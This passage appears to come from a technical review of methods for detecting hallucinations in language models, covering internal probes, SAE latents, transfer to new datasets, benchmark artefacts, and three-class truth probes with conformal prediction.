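The argument is partly circular. Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by how much they depend on attention to the name, so we should expect associated hallucinations to depend on it more. They acknowledge this and offer as independent validation an experiment in which they corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token. Correct answers and associated hallucinations again changed the most. But an answer that relies on attention to the name will usually change if the name's hidden states are corrupted, so this check is not fully independent.

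The geometry of the last token's hidden states has a similar weakness. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the average cosine similarity between these states is about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, compared with 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. This is roughly what we would expect if attention brings in a lot of person-specific information for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but little for unassociated ones.

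Other checks depend less on how the hallucinations were labelled. The length of the name's hidden states reflects processing at the name, before attention carries information from it to the last token. This length is close to that of correct answers in associated hallucinations, but about 5% smaller in unassociated hallucinations in layers 10 to 15. Popularity comes from outside the model. The resampling test uses only the model's outputs, although answers that depend strongly on a name may also tend to be more stable. Together, these checks make it likely that the two classes differ in more than the attention score used to define them.

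The labels partly explain the AUROCs above 0.9 for unassociated hallucinations, because a probe that measures how much information has arrived from the name should separate these errors from most correct answers. The labels do not explain the low scores for associated hallucinations. Selecting errors that depend on the name would not remove a separate signal of truth from the activations, so the probes could still have detected one. The best probe reached 0.69, which suggests that the activations tested contain a weak signal at most.

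These classes do not separate facts missing from the training data from facts the model failed to recall. Cheang and colleagues did not check the training data, so an associated hallucination about someone's spouse may concern either kind of fact.

### When a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Ferrando and colleagues found latents that separate known from unknown entities. In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino found a similar latent, with an AUROC of 0.814, in the larger Qwen3.6-27B. Latents of this kind seem to help determine whether Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question.

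That model appears to decline by default. Any exchange between a user and an assistant activates a group of latents that promote a "can't answer" response, and unfamiliar names activate them more strongly. Latents for familiar people and topics inhibit the group, which lets the model answer. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball, but when the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it apologises. Artificially activating the "known answer" latents on the Batkin question makes the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

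The mechanism can misfire if the model has information about a person but not the fact in question. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. It refused the same request about a less well-known researcher. Some of the "known answer" latents were weakly active on Karpathy's name, and inhibiting them strongly enough made the model refuse in his case too. The wrong answer resembles an associated hallucination because Karpathy's link to the paper is their shared field.

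This evidence comes from a handful of prompts, and the interventions had to push the latents far beyond their normal strength. Activating the "unknown name" latents on the Michael Jordan question was not enough to cause a refusal, so the circuit is probably only part of what determines whether the model answers. But it suggests one reason why a model may answer a question about a celebrity when it would decline the same question about a stranger, which is that the circuit responds to how familiar the person is rather than to the particular fact in question.

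### Confident errors about facts the model can recall

Missing knowledge could explain the Karpathy answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that missing knowledge could not explain. They kept questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions that a model answered correctly six times, once by always choosing the most likely token and five times by sampling. They then asked the same questions after a short preamble. One preamble imitates a child who wants help with a school project, and the other describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a difficult test.

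Some answers became wrong, and Simhi and colleagues measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated correct answers from hallucinations, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations still counted as certain. With the child preamble, about 20% of Mistral-7B's hallucinations had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the version fine-tuned to follow instructions, about 20% were above 0.9. In their one comparison of model sizes, Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version, and sometimes slightly more certain.

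These errors are more than random noise, because many of them recur under both preambles. Simhi and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of questions that led to high-certainty hallucinations under both preambles by the number that did so under at least one. For Llama on TriviaQA, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the result was 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size.

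The preambles limit what one can conclude about ordinary use. In the Alice and Bob preamble, both students only need to pass and guessing is better than leaving a blank, so a wrong answer may be a plausible continuation of the story. The child preamble has no such cue, which makes its results more convincing. The 10% to 40% figure is a share of the errors on questions the model can otherwise answer, so it doesn't measure how common confident errors are overall.

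The errors that Simhi and colleagues found are unrecalled facts, since the model gives the right answer under a different prompt. They may also be associated hallucinations, but Simhi and colleagues did not measure dependence on a name. Cheang and colleagues did not test whether another prompt would produce the right answer. A method that flags only uncertain answers misses the error in both cases.

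### Separating uncertainty from incorrectness

If a model can be certain and wrong, its activations might encode uncertainty separately from error. Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, used published SAEs to look for latents specific to each. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the model's probabilities for those options. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain, and left out the rest. One comparison then varied only confidence and the other only correctness:

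- Uncertainty latents are more active on uncertain correct answers than on confident correct ones.
- Incorrectness latents are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident correct ones.
- Confounded latents pass both tests.

In Llama, 700 latents passed only the uncertainty test, 255 passed only the incorrectness test and 102 passed both. Patel and colleagues then suppressed latents by setting their activity to zero and measured the effect on accuracy. Suppressing a single uncertainty latent in the last layer lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.2 percentage points. They also tested 137 incorrectness latents. Suppressing them had almost no effect in 68% of cases, and the average change was −0.03 points.

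The study selected 55 confounded latents for which suppressing each one alone lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. Suppressing all 55 together on held-out questions raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut average entropy by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing random latents selected in the same way had almost no effect. The study counts both changes as improvements, but a model that gets 37% of the questions wrong should remain fairly uncertain. The intervention made Llama much more confident but only slightly more accurate, so it probably also produced more confident errors.

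The confounded latents were also the most useful for detection. A classifier using three of them, from layer 18, predicted whether Llama's answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.787. When the model answered only the 53% of questions with the best classifier scores, accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. When Patel and colleagues offered the model a fifth option, "I don't know", accuracy rose only to 64%, although the model answered 91% of the questions. The entropy of the model's output reached an AUROC of 0.805, so withholding answers when entropy is high might work at least as well as using the three latents, but the study does not report that comparison.

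Patel and colleagues conclude that models encode errors in latents that have little influence on the output. A simpler explanation is that many of the incorrectness latents do not encode error at all. The study tested thousands of latents at a significance threshold of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests, so up to 50 of every 1,000 unrelated latents would pass by chance. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness latents kept their classification, compared with 90.2% of the confounded ones. Classifiers trained on the incorrectness latents predicted correctness barely better than chance.

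If so, the study supports Cheang and colleagues in a different setting. The incorrectness test compared confident wrong answers with confident right ones and found little that reliably distinguished them. But SAE latents may be poorly suited to finding such a signal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, a much older and smaller model, no single latent explained more than 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%. Tests that examine one latent at a time can easily miss a signal spread across many.

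### Is the information missing, or do probes read it badly?

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. In the position paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) conjecture that activations often lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones. They point out that although models can be well calibrated, published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

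To show the practical effect of such scores, Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding the least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining ones were wrong also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the share of correct answers withheld was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

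These figures show how well current methods work, but better methods might get more from the same activations. Yona and colleagues therefore add other evidence: probes transfer poorly to new datasets, models make confident errors like those Simhi and colleagues describe, and training models to confess to intentional safety violations does not carry over to hallucinations. None of this is conclusive. A probe that fails on new data may have detected real information in a form specific to its training set. The models that Simhi and colleagues tested had the right answers available, since they gave them whenever the preamble was missing.

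*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) argues that information about whether an answer is correct is often present in the model, but that earlier probes were applied to the wrong token. In the sentence "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the final token comes several words after the answer, "Hartford". Probing the tokens of the exact answer instead raised the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics questions. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gain on TriviaQA was much smaller, from 0.81 to 0.83.

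They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick the one it rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions on which Mistral usually gave a wrong answer or had no clear preference. So the activations contained information about correctness that the model's usual answer did not reflect. However, groups selected because the model does badly on them leave the most room for improvement. The method also can only help if at least one of the 30 answers is right.

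Orgad and colleagues also trained probes to predict what kind of error a model would make. The probes achieved AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that led to more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples. Cheang and colleagues obtained similarly low values for associated hallucinations, although their probe separated errors from correct answers, while Orgad's separated one type of error from every other outcome. Even so, the evidence for hidden knowledge is weakest for stable errors.

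Both sides may be right about different errors. If the training data never mentioned a person's spouse, a detector cannot find the name in the activations and can only look for signs that the model has little relevant information. A strong false association hides those signs. If the model can give the right answer under another prompt, the information is in its weights, but it may not reach the activations on the prompt that fails.

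Yona and colleagues accept that better probes could help, but they doubt that models have a general representation of truth that covers every obscure fact. They would rather train models so that the doubt they express matches the uncertainty in their predictions. This should help with unassociated hallucinations, where Cheang and colleagues found that the model spreads its probability over many answers. Associated hallucinations have low entropy, much like correct answers, so a model that expressed its uncertainty faithfully would still state most of them confidently. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and think that only giving the model more knowledge can fix them.

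The weak results on associated hallucinations do not prove that the information is missing. Cheang and colleagues' best probe read only the last layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues usually found the strongest signal at the answer tokens in the middle to later layers. A direct test would apply probes at those tokens and layers to associated hallucinations alone. If they still scored below 0.7, the case that the information is missing would be much stronger.

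## What does a detector report on inputs unlike its training data?

Detectors miss the confident errors described so far even on questions like those in their training data. In use, they also receive less familiar inputs. If a detector was trained only on English trivia, a Portuguese question about parking permits may produce a hidden state unlike any in its training data, yet the detector still outputs a number between 0 and 1. Ideally, it would also warn that the input is unfamiliar, but the formula of an ordinary linear probe provides no way to do so.

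### Why the score carries no warning

In the probe's logistic formula, the hidden state h affects the score only through the logit, z = w · h + b. Any change in h has a part along the weight vector w and a part v at right angles to it. If t is the distance moved along w, and ‖w‖ is the length of w, the new state is

h′ = h + t w/‖w‖ + v, where w · v = 0

and the new logit is

w · h′ + b = z + t‖w‖

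The score does not depend on the vector v. In a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, 4,095 independent directions are at right angles to w. A state can move any distance in these directions, far beyond the training data, without changing the score.

By contrast, movement along w changes the logit in proportion to the distance, which drives the score towards 0 or 1. Suppose the logits of the training examples lie between −4 and 4. A logit of 4 gives a score of 0.982, which implies that about one such answer in 56 is correct. A state twice as far out, with a logit of 8, gets 0.9997, or about one in 3,000. The probe reaches this second score by extrapolating linearly beyond its training data, and a few hundred labelled answers cannot support odds that extreme.

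The direction of the change determines which effect dominates. A very unusual input can receive an ordinary score because, in 4,096 dimensions, a displacement in a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along w (64 is the square root of 4,096). A displacement that would raise the logit by 8 if it pointed along w would typically change it by about 0.125 in a random direction, enough to move a score from 0.50 to 0.53.

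Real changes of topic or language are systematic and may shift all the hidden states in a similar way. If that shift adds 4 to every logit, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.1 becomes 0.86. The order of the answers doesn't change, so AUROC stays the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would now flag almost everything. AUROC falls when the order changes, for instance because a different direction separates right from wrong answers in the new data.

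Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network does not solve the problem. The usual networks compute piecewise linear functions, so far enough out along any straight line, the input stays within one piece and the logit is again a linear function of distance. Its magnitude grows without limit unless the slope is zero.

A probe of this kind is a point estimate. Training keeps one set of weights and discards every other set that would fit the examples almost as well, even though those sets might give very different outputs for the Portuguese question. Some methods preserve these differences or measure the input's distance from the training data, but most published detectors do neither.

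### How well probes transfer to new datasets

The derivation shows what can go wrong, but only experiments can show how often it does. Comparisons between published probes are hard to interpret because the probes differ in several respects at once, including the signal they read, the labels and the test data. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, varied these choices separately. They used five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets in three formats:

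- short answers (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA)
- yes-or-no questions (BoolQ and StrategyQA)
- multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC)

Each dataset had 1,000 questions or slightly more, and the researchers used 80% of them for training. For each answer, they extracted 19 kinds of features from the hidden states, output probabilities and attention, and fitted a separate linear probe on each kind.

The lookback ratio compares, for each attention head, the average attention to prompt tokens with the average attention to earlier answer tokens. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ from layer to layer, and the third is the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. The covariance determinant is one of the two layer measures, used alone.

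| Feature | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state of the last token, last layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to the most recent tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
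| Covariance determinant | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

The first column of AUROCs averages five models and five runs, while the other two come from a single run with Qwen3-8B. Small differences between columns therefore mean little, but this mismatch is unlikely to explain the large drops. The AUROC of probes on raw hidden states fell by about 3 points on a new dataset in the same format and by about 20 points when the format changed.

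The lookback ratio transferred almost perfectly within a format but fell nearly to chance across formats. Prompt length may partly explain the drop. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the average weight per prompt token tends to fall as the prompt gets longer, whether or not the answer is right.

Only internal variance held up in both tests, but using it lowered the score on the original dataset by about 7 points. Srey and colleagues also count the ten highest token probabilities among the robust features, but the figures above do not support that. The covariance determinant's apparent improvement is not evidence of robustness either, because a probe with a single number as input learns little more than whether high values indicate right or wrong answers. Srey and colleagues found that this direction was unstable, and probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test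 answers in nearly opposite orders. Probes using only entropy scored 0.389 on new datasets and 0.421 on new formats, so they tended to rate right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

When the researchers repeated the transfer test on Gemma 3 12B, the ranking of features changed substantially, so a feature that is robust in one model may not be in another. Probes with more capacity than a linear probe improved some of the weaker features but generally transferred worse, perhaps because they fitted more of the patterns specific to each dataset.

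#### From short answers to longer texts

In a harder test, Srey and colleagues applied probes trained on all seven question datasets together to claims from longer texts. Three models wrote texts on 500 subjects, including people, books and cities. Another language model split the texts into single factual claims, and a different one judged each claim. For Qwen3-8B, the average AUROC over eight sets of subjects was 0.577 for the last hidden state and 0.681 for internal variance.

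The entropy of the model's output probabilities, used directly as a score with no training or labelled data, reached 0.682. It also did slightly better than the internal-variance probe on the other two models, even though internal variance was the most robust feature in the benchmark tests.

Training a probe on more labelled claims from one set improved its performance mostly on that set. With 64 labelled claims from a set of biographies, a probe on Qwen3-8B's last hidden state scored 0.648 on further claims from that set and averaged 0.581 over the eight other sets. With 256 labels, the scores rose to 0.782 and 0.620. This resembles Young's artificial example, where only data from elsewhere could remove the remaining uncertainty.

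### Accuracy nearby, consistency far away

When a detector loses accuracy on new questions, its score may still track something useful. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what that might be by training ten open-weight models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the correct option. A modified copy of each model makes only the predictions, while the original model answers the questions. The training adjusted small sets of extra weights inside each copy as well as a linear probe on its last layer, so the results may not carry over to probes on an unchanged model.

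The researchers compared the predictions with two properties of the original model. Accuracy is the probability it gives to the correct option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are on any option, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. Suppose a model gives 97% to one wrong option out of four and 1% to each of the others. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. Both values are high for a model that puts 97% on the right option, and accuracy and consistency differ clearly only when a model is confidently wrong.

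The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and Yax and colleagues held out whole topics within each subject for testing. Before training, they asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, and the answers had almost no correlation with accuracy (r = 0.04). After training, the probe's output correlated with accuracy at r = 0.73 on the held-out topics. Part of this gain may come from using a probe instead of asking the model, since the comparison changed both the training and the way confidence was measured.

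The table shows the correlations for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The lower two rows come from a second version of the experiment, with the probe in the middle of the network.

| Test questions and probe position | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, last layer | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Arithmetic, last layer | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Medicine, middle layer | 0.88 | 0.76 |
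| Arithmetic, middle layer | 0.88 | 0.86 |

On the medical questions, the last-layer probe often assigned high confidence to answers that were almost certainly wrong, because the model reliably chose the same wrong option. The probe never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, although the true accuracy was often lower. On arithmetic, its predictions matched the true accuracy almost perfectly.

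Yax and colleagues attribute the contrast to how close the test topics were to the training topics. The medical test covered ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases, none of which appeared in training. The arithmetic test covered multiplication by a one-digit number, while the training data included multiplication by two- and three-digit numbers as well as addition and subtraction. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency more closely than accuracy. The same was true of models trained on science or medicine on every test set, including arithmetic.

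They also used a separate model that turns text into vectors to measure how far each test question was from the 100 most similar training questions. The farther away a question was, the closer the prediction tended to be to consistency rather than accuracy (r = 0.49). Arithmetic questions all resemble one another, so part of this correlation may reflect the difference between arithmetic and other questions rather than distance itself.

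The order of learning supports their account. On science and medicine, the predictions began to track consistency early in training. They began to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions. This suggests that the models first learned to use a signal available for any question, then memorised how well they did on particular ones. Probes in the middle of the network tracked this signal about as well, though they largely failed to track accuracy, so the signal is not just a trace of the output probabilities in the last layer.

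If plain probes behave similarly, they will be weakest on unfamiliar topics where the model is confidently wrong. Associated hallucinations, which arise from strong but false associations, are likely to be consistent, so a score that tracks consistency would misclassify them as correct. The result also fits Kossen and colleagues' finding that semantic entropy probes transfer better than accuracy probes, because semantic entropy itself measures agreement among answers.

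Consistency and accuracy are usually correlated in a competent model, and the contrast was small on science and medicine, where the two correlations differed by 0.12 on average across the ten models. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the models answered without reasoning first.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

A detector may also do well on its own benchmark because of the wording of the answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compares 22 detection methods on six collections of labelled answers. In four of the collections, the prompt contains both the correct answer and a hallucinated one. To test how much the text alone reveals, the paper includes a control that uses no language model. The control measures the word overlap between the hallucinated answer and the reference answer, giving rarer words more weight.

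This control reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a collection of general questions. It scored 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. It performed at chance on the two remaining collections, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as freely generated. Differences in the control's score accounted for 81% of the variation in the detectors' AUROCs on the first four collections, but only 8% on the other two.

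Most methods failed when they could not use the wording as a clue. On HaluBench, a freely generated collection covering several domains, two supervised probes reached 0.91, while every method that needs no labels scored near chance. The two probes were a version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier and a new probe that reads differences between layers. On RAGTruth, where the answers are supposed to follow source documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

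The control compares answers directly with the reference, which a detector normally cannot do. It is a fair test only where the reference also appears in the prompt, and even there, an equally high score does not prove that a detector relies on the same clue. The RAGTruth experiment could have missed a weak signal, because the collection contained only 500 answers, with a fifth set aside for testing. But the general concern is consistent with the pilot by Lee and colleagues, in which the direction that separated prepared true and false answers was useless on answers the model had written itself.

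These artefacts also affect how to interpret poor transfer. If a probe's weights mostly reflect the style of invented answers in one dataset, there is no reason to expect the probe to detect errors in another. Because its AUROC was high on the first dataset, a drop on the second would look like a loss of the ability to detect errors, even though the probe never had that ability.

Word overlap also causes errors in the labels, because many researchers mark an answer as correct if it shares enough words with the reference answer. Srey and colleagues found that labels from one such measure, ROUGE-L, matched a human annotator's on only 55 of 100 answers from the science dataset SciQ, while labels from a language model judge matched on 94. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently had the highest AUROC.

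### Training questions that are too easy

A probe can learn the signs of uncertainty only if the language model is uncertain about some of the training questions. Suppose the model answers every question correctly, so that every label is y = 0. The loss for each example is then −log(1 − p), which training can push towards zero by making the bias b very negative, and nothing in the data determines the weights w. The probe gives almost every input a score near 0, including hard questions that the model gets wrong. Even if 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong, the probe has only 50 errors from which to learn thousands of weights.

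In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) expect this problem to grow as models improve. They cite Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions designed to stay difficult. Leading models' accuracy on it rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year. Developers may also add published questions to later training data, which makes them easy for the next model.

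To simulate the problem, Hager and colleagues collected 1,000 science and common-sense questions that a small model had answered correctly. The three models they studied, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, all scored above 90% on these questions. The researchers then tested probes on much harder questions from GPQA, which domain experts wrote, and from the science and mathematics parts of MMLU-Pro.

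Their remedy is to train the probe on a deliberately damaged copy of the model. One way to damage it is dropout, which randomly switches off some of the activity in the attention layers. The other is unlearning, which fine-tunes the copy so that its loss on the easy questions rises instead of falling:

θ_new = θ + λ ∇ℓ(θ)

Here θ is the copy's weights, ℓ is its loss on those questions, and λ is the step size. Ordinary training would subtract the last term. The damaged copy is less certain and makes more mistakes, which gives the probe examples of uncertainty to learn from. The researchers then apply the probe to the original model.

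A copy with too little damage still answers nearly everything correctly, but too much damage makes its hidden states unlike those of the original, so the probe again faces unfamiliar inputs. Hager and colleagues assume that no hard questions are available for tuning, so they choose the damage level at which the probe's outputs on the easy questions vary the most. They report notably better calibration on the hard questions, with little loss on the easy ones.

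This supplies examples of uncertainty that the original training data lacked. But the new probe is still a point estimate, and its score can stay fixed or become extreme on inputs that resemble neither the easy questions nor the damaged copy's states.

### How wide were the successful shifts?

Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer in *DRIFT*, where they trained a small neural network on the hidden states of a middle layer. (This is a different method from Hussain and Kantarcioglu's layer-difference probe, which has the same name.) They tested transfer with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets: TriviaQA, NQ-Open, WebQuestions and MMLU-Pro. They trained a detector on each dataset in turn and tested it on the other three, always using layer 19 so that the test data could not influence the choice.

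Most of the resulting AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 when the detector was given only the question, and between 0.75 and 0.93 when it was also given the answer. Detectors tested on their own training dataset, with the best layer for each, scored 0.82 to 0.87 using only the question and 0.87 to 0.94 using the answer as well. Bhatnagar and colleagues conclude that one detector could serve diverse queries without retraining.

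The shifts in this test were fairly narrow. TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions all ask for short answers to factual questions in English, and two of them draw on Google searches. Six of the twelve pairs of different training and test datasets therefore keep the same format, and Srey and colleagues also found that probes on hidden states lost little performance in that case. The other six pairs involve MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice dataset, so they change both the dataset and the format. None of the tests involves another language or longer texts.

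Good results on those six pairs would still be better than what Srey and colleagues found across formats. The difference may come from using a middle layer or from the much larger datasets (TriviaQA alone has 99,000 questions). Or the detector may track consistency, as the middle-layer probes of Yax and colleagues did, in which case it would transfer well on average but still miss errors that the model makes every time. Bhatnagar and colleagues do not report results for such errors separately.

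AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but the router that Srey and colleagues propose also needs a threshold. It answers a question with the small model when the predicted risk is low and passes it to a stronger model when the risk is high. Shifting every logit by the same amount can make the threshold useless without changing AUROC. For example, a router with a threshold chosen on English trivia could send nearly every Portuguese question to the stronger model, or almost none. Calibration can be poor even on familiar data. For the last hidden state, Srey and colleagues found an average gap of about 22 percentage points between predicted and observed accuracy on held-out questions from the training dataset.

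## Can a detector answer "neither true nor false"?

A two-class linear probe cannot output "neither". It computes w · h + b from a statement's hidden state h and labels the statement true if the result is positive and false if it is negative. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" names a city and a country that do not exist, but the probe still labels it true or false. Its score need not be close to 0.5 either. The probe is trained to separate true statements about real places from false ones, and that data does not determine how it scores statements about invented places.

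Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, propose a probe with a third class. They define the classes by how much support a model's internal knowledge K gives to a statement φ and to its negation ¬φ:

- True: P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- False: P(¬φ | K) ≥ ξ
- Neither: P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

Suppose the thresholds ζ and ξ, which lie between 0 and 1, are both 0.7. A model that gives 0.95 to "Riga is in Latvia" and 0.02 to its negation counts the statement as true. If it gives 0.1 to the Staakess statement and 0.1 to its negation, it counts the statement as neither true nor false. These numbers cannot be ordinary probabilities, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. They make more sense as amounts of evidence, which can be low for both a statement and its negation. With ordinary probabilities, "neither" would just be the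 range from 0.3 to 0.7, and a two-class probe with a middle band could identify it.

### What earlier probes assume

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad attribute the weaknesses of earlier probes to three flawed assumptions. One is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single direction, which leaves no separate place for missing knowledge.

True/false probes also assume that the labels in a dataset match what the model has learned. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled false, but a model that has never encountered Bissau has no basis for either verdict. This mismatch makes scores hard to interpret. A score of 0.5 may mean that the language model is uncertain, or that the probe separates true from false badly in that region of activation space even though the model has learned the answer. Applying a sigmoid puts the score between 0 and 1 but does not make it a calibrated probability.

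The remaining assumption is that the last token, which is the full stop in "Boston is in the US.", carries the whole signal. Orgad and colleagues found that probes work better on the tokens of the answer itself, which counts against this assumption.

### How the three-class probe works

The proposed probe is called sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. Multiple-instance learning is a way of training on groups of examples, or bags, when only the group has a label. Here each statement is a bag, and its token vectors from one layer are the examples. Training proceeds as follows:

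1. Choose a class, for instance "true". True statements become positive bags and all others negative bags. The method assumes that at least one token in a positive bag carries the signal, and that no token in a negative bag does.
2. Fit a linear classifier f(h) = θ · h + β. Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower. In a positive bag of n tokens, only the average has a target, which is at least (2 − n)/n. For ten tokens this is −0.8, the average when one token scores +1 and nine score −1.
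3. Relabel the tokens in the positive bags. A token becomes a positive example if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part of the statement that settles its truth. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", only "Latvia." qualifies. All other tokens become negative examples.
4. Fit a new linear classifier to the relabelled tokens, ignoring the bags.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for "false" and "neither", which gives three one-against-all probes.
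6. Rescale the three outputs with fitted constants, z = a f + c, and convert them to probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j). If z is 2 for true, 0 for false and 1 for neither, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

The classifiers in steps 2 and 4 are support vector machines (SVMs), which find the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. A final step, conformal prediction, turns the probabilities into a set of labels.

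### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labelled data held back from training, the calibration data, to decide which labels it can rule out. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reserve about 20% of each dataset for this. For each candidate label y, they compute a nonconformity score, which is low if y has a clear lead over the other labels:

s(y) = (1 − (p_y − highest probability among the other labels)) / 2

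Suppose we compute s for the correct label of each of 19 calibration statements, and the two highest scores are 0.55 and 0.70. If a new statement comes from the same source, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks relative to the other 19, so it has a 90% chance (18/20) of being no higher than the 18th smallest, which is 0.55. If we give each new statement all the labels with s ≤ 0.55, they will include the correct one 90% of the time.

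The table applies this threshold to two invented statements, along with a lower threshold that a more accurate probe might have.

| Probabilities (true, false, neither) | s for each label | Labels at threshold 0.55 | Labels at threshold 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.175, 0.875, 0.825 | true | true |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 0.49, 0.68, 0.51 | true, neither | none |

A set with one label is a definite verdict, and a set with several means that the calibration data do not justify choosing between them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad interpret an empty set as a sign that the input is too unusual for any of the classes. This interpretation does not hold for their score if all labels share one threshold, as in the example. The leading label always scores at most 0.5, and every other label scores at least 0.5. A threshold above 0.5 therefore never produces an empty set, and one below 0.5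 never produces a set with two labels. The threshold falls below 0.5 when the correct label leads in more than about 90% of the calibration statements, so whether a close call gets two labels or none depends on the probe's accuracy. A very unusual input still gets a single label if the probe gives 0.99 for "true".

The 90% is also only an average over all statements. Coverage could be 97.5% for four fifths of them and 60% for the rest. The figure also does not apply separately to definite verdicts. If half of all sets contained every label, those sets would always be right, and the other half could be wrong 20% of the time.

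The guarantee also requires that calibration data and new data be exchangeable, meaning roughly that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties. A probe calibrated on English statements about cities has no guarantee for Portuguese questions about parking permits, because the new scores are no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. Coverage could fall to 50%, and nothing in the prediction sets would show it.

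### The datasets and results

The three datasets contain simple statements about two things, in both affirmative and negated form. "Neither" statements use invented names.

| Dataset | Subject | True | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | cities and countries | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 |
| Medical Indications | medicines and diseases | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 |
| Word Definitions | nouns and their meanings | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 |

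Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. The table gives sAwMIL's average over the 16 models, without the conformal step.

| Training dataset | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
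|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medical Indications | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Word Definitions | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

Two-class probes often lose much of their accuracy on new datasets, so transfer here is fairly good, especially from Word Definitions, which covers the widest range of topics. The values are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer for each model and pair of datasets, and choosing that layer requires labels for the new data. With the conformal step, the average on new datasets rose from 0.63 to 0.82 for probes trained on cities, from 0.76 to 0.88 for medicines and from 0.81 to 0.86 for word definitions. The higher values exclude statements on which the probe abstained.

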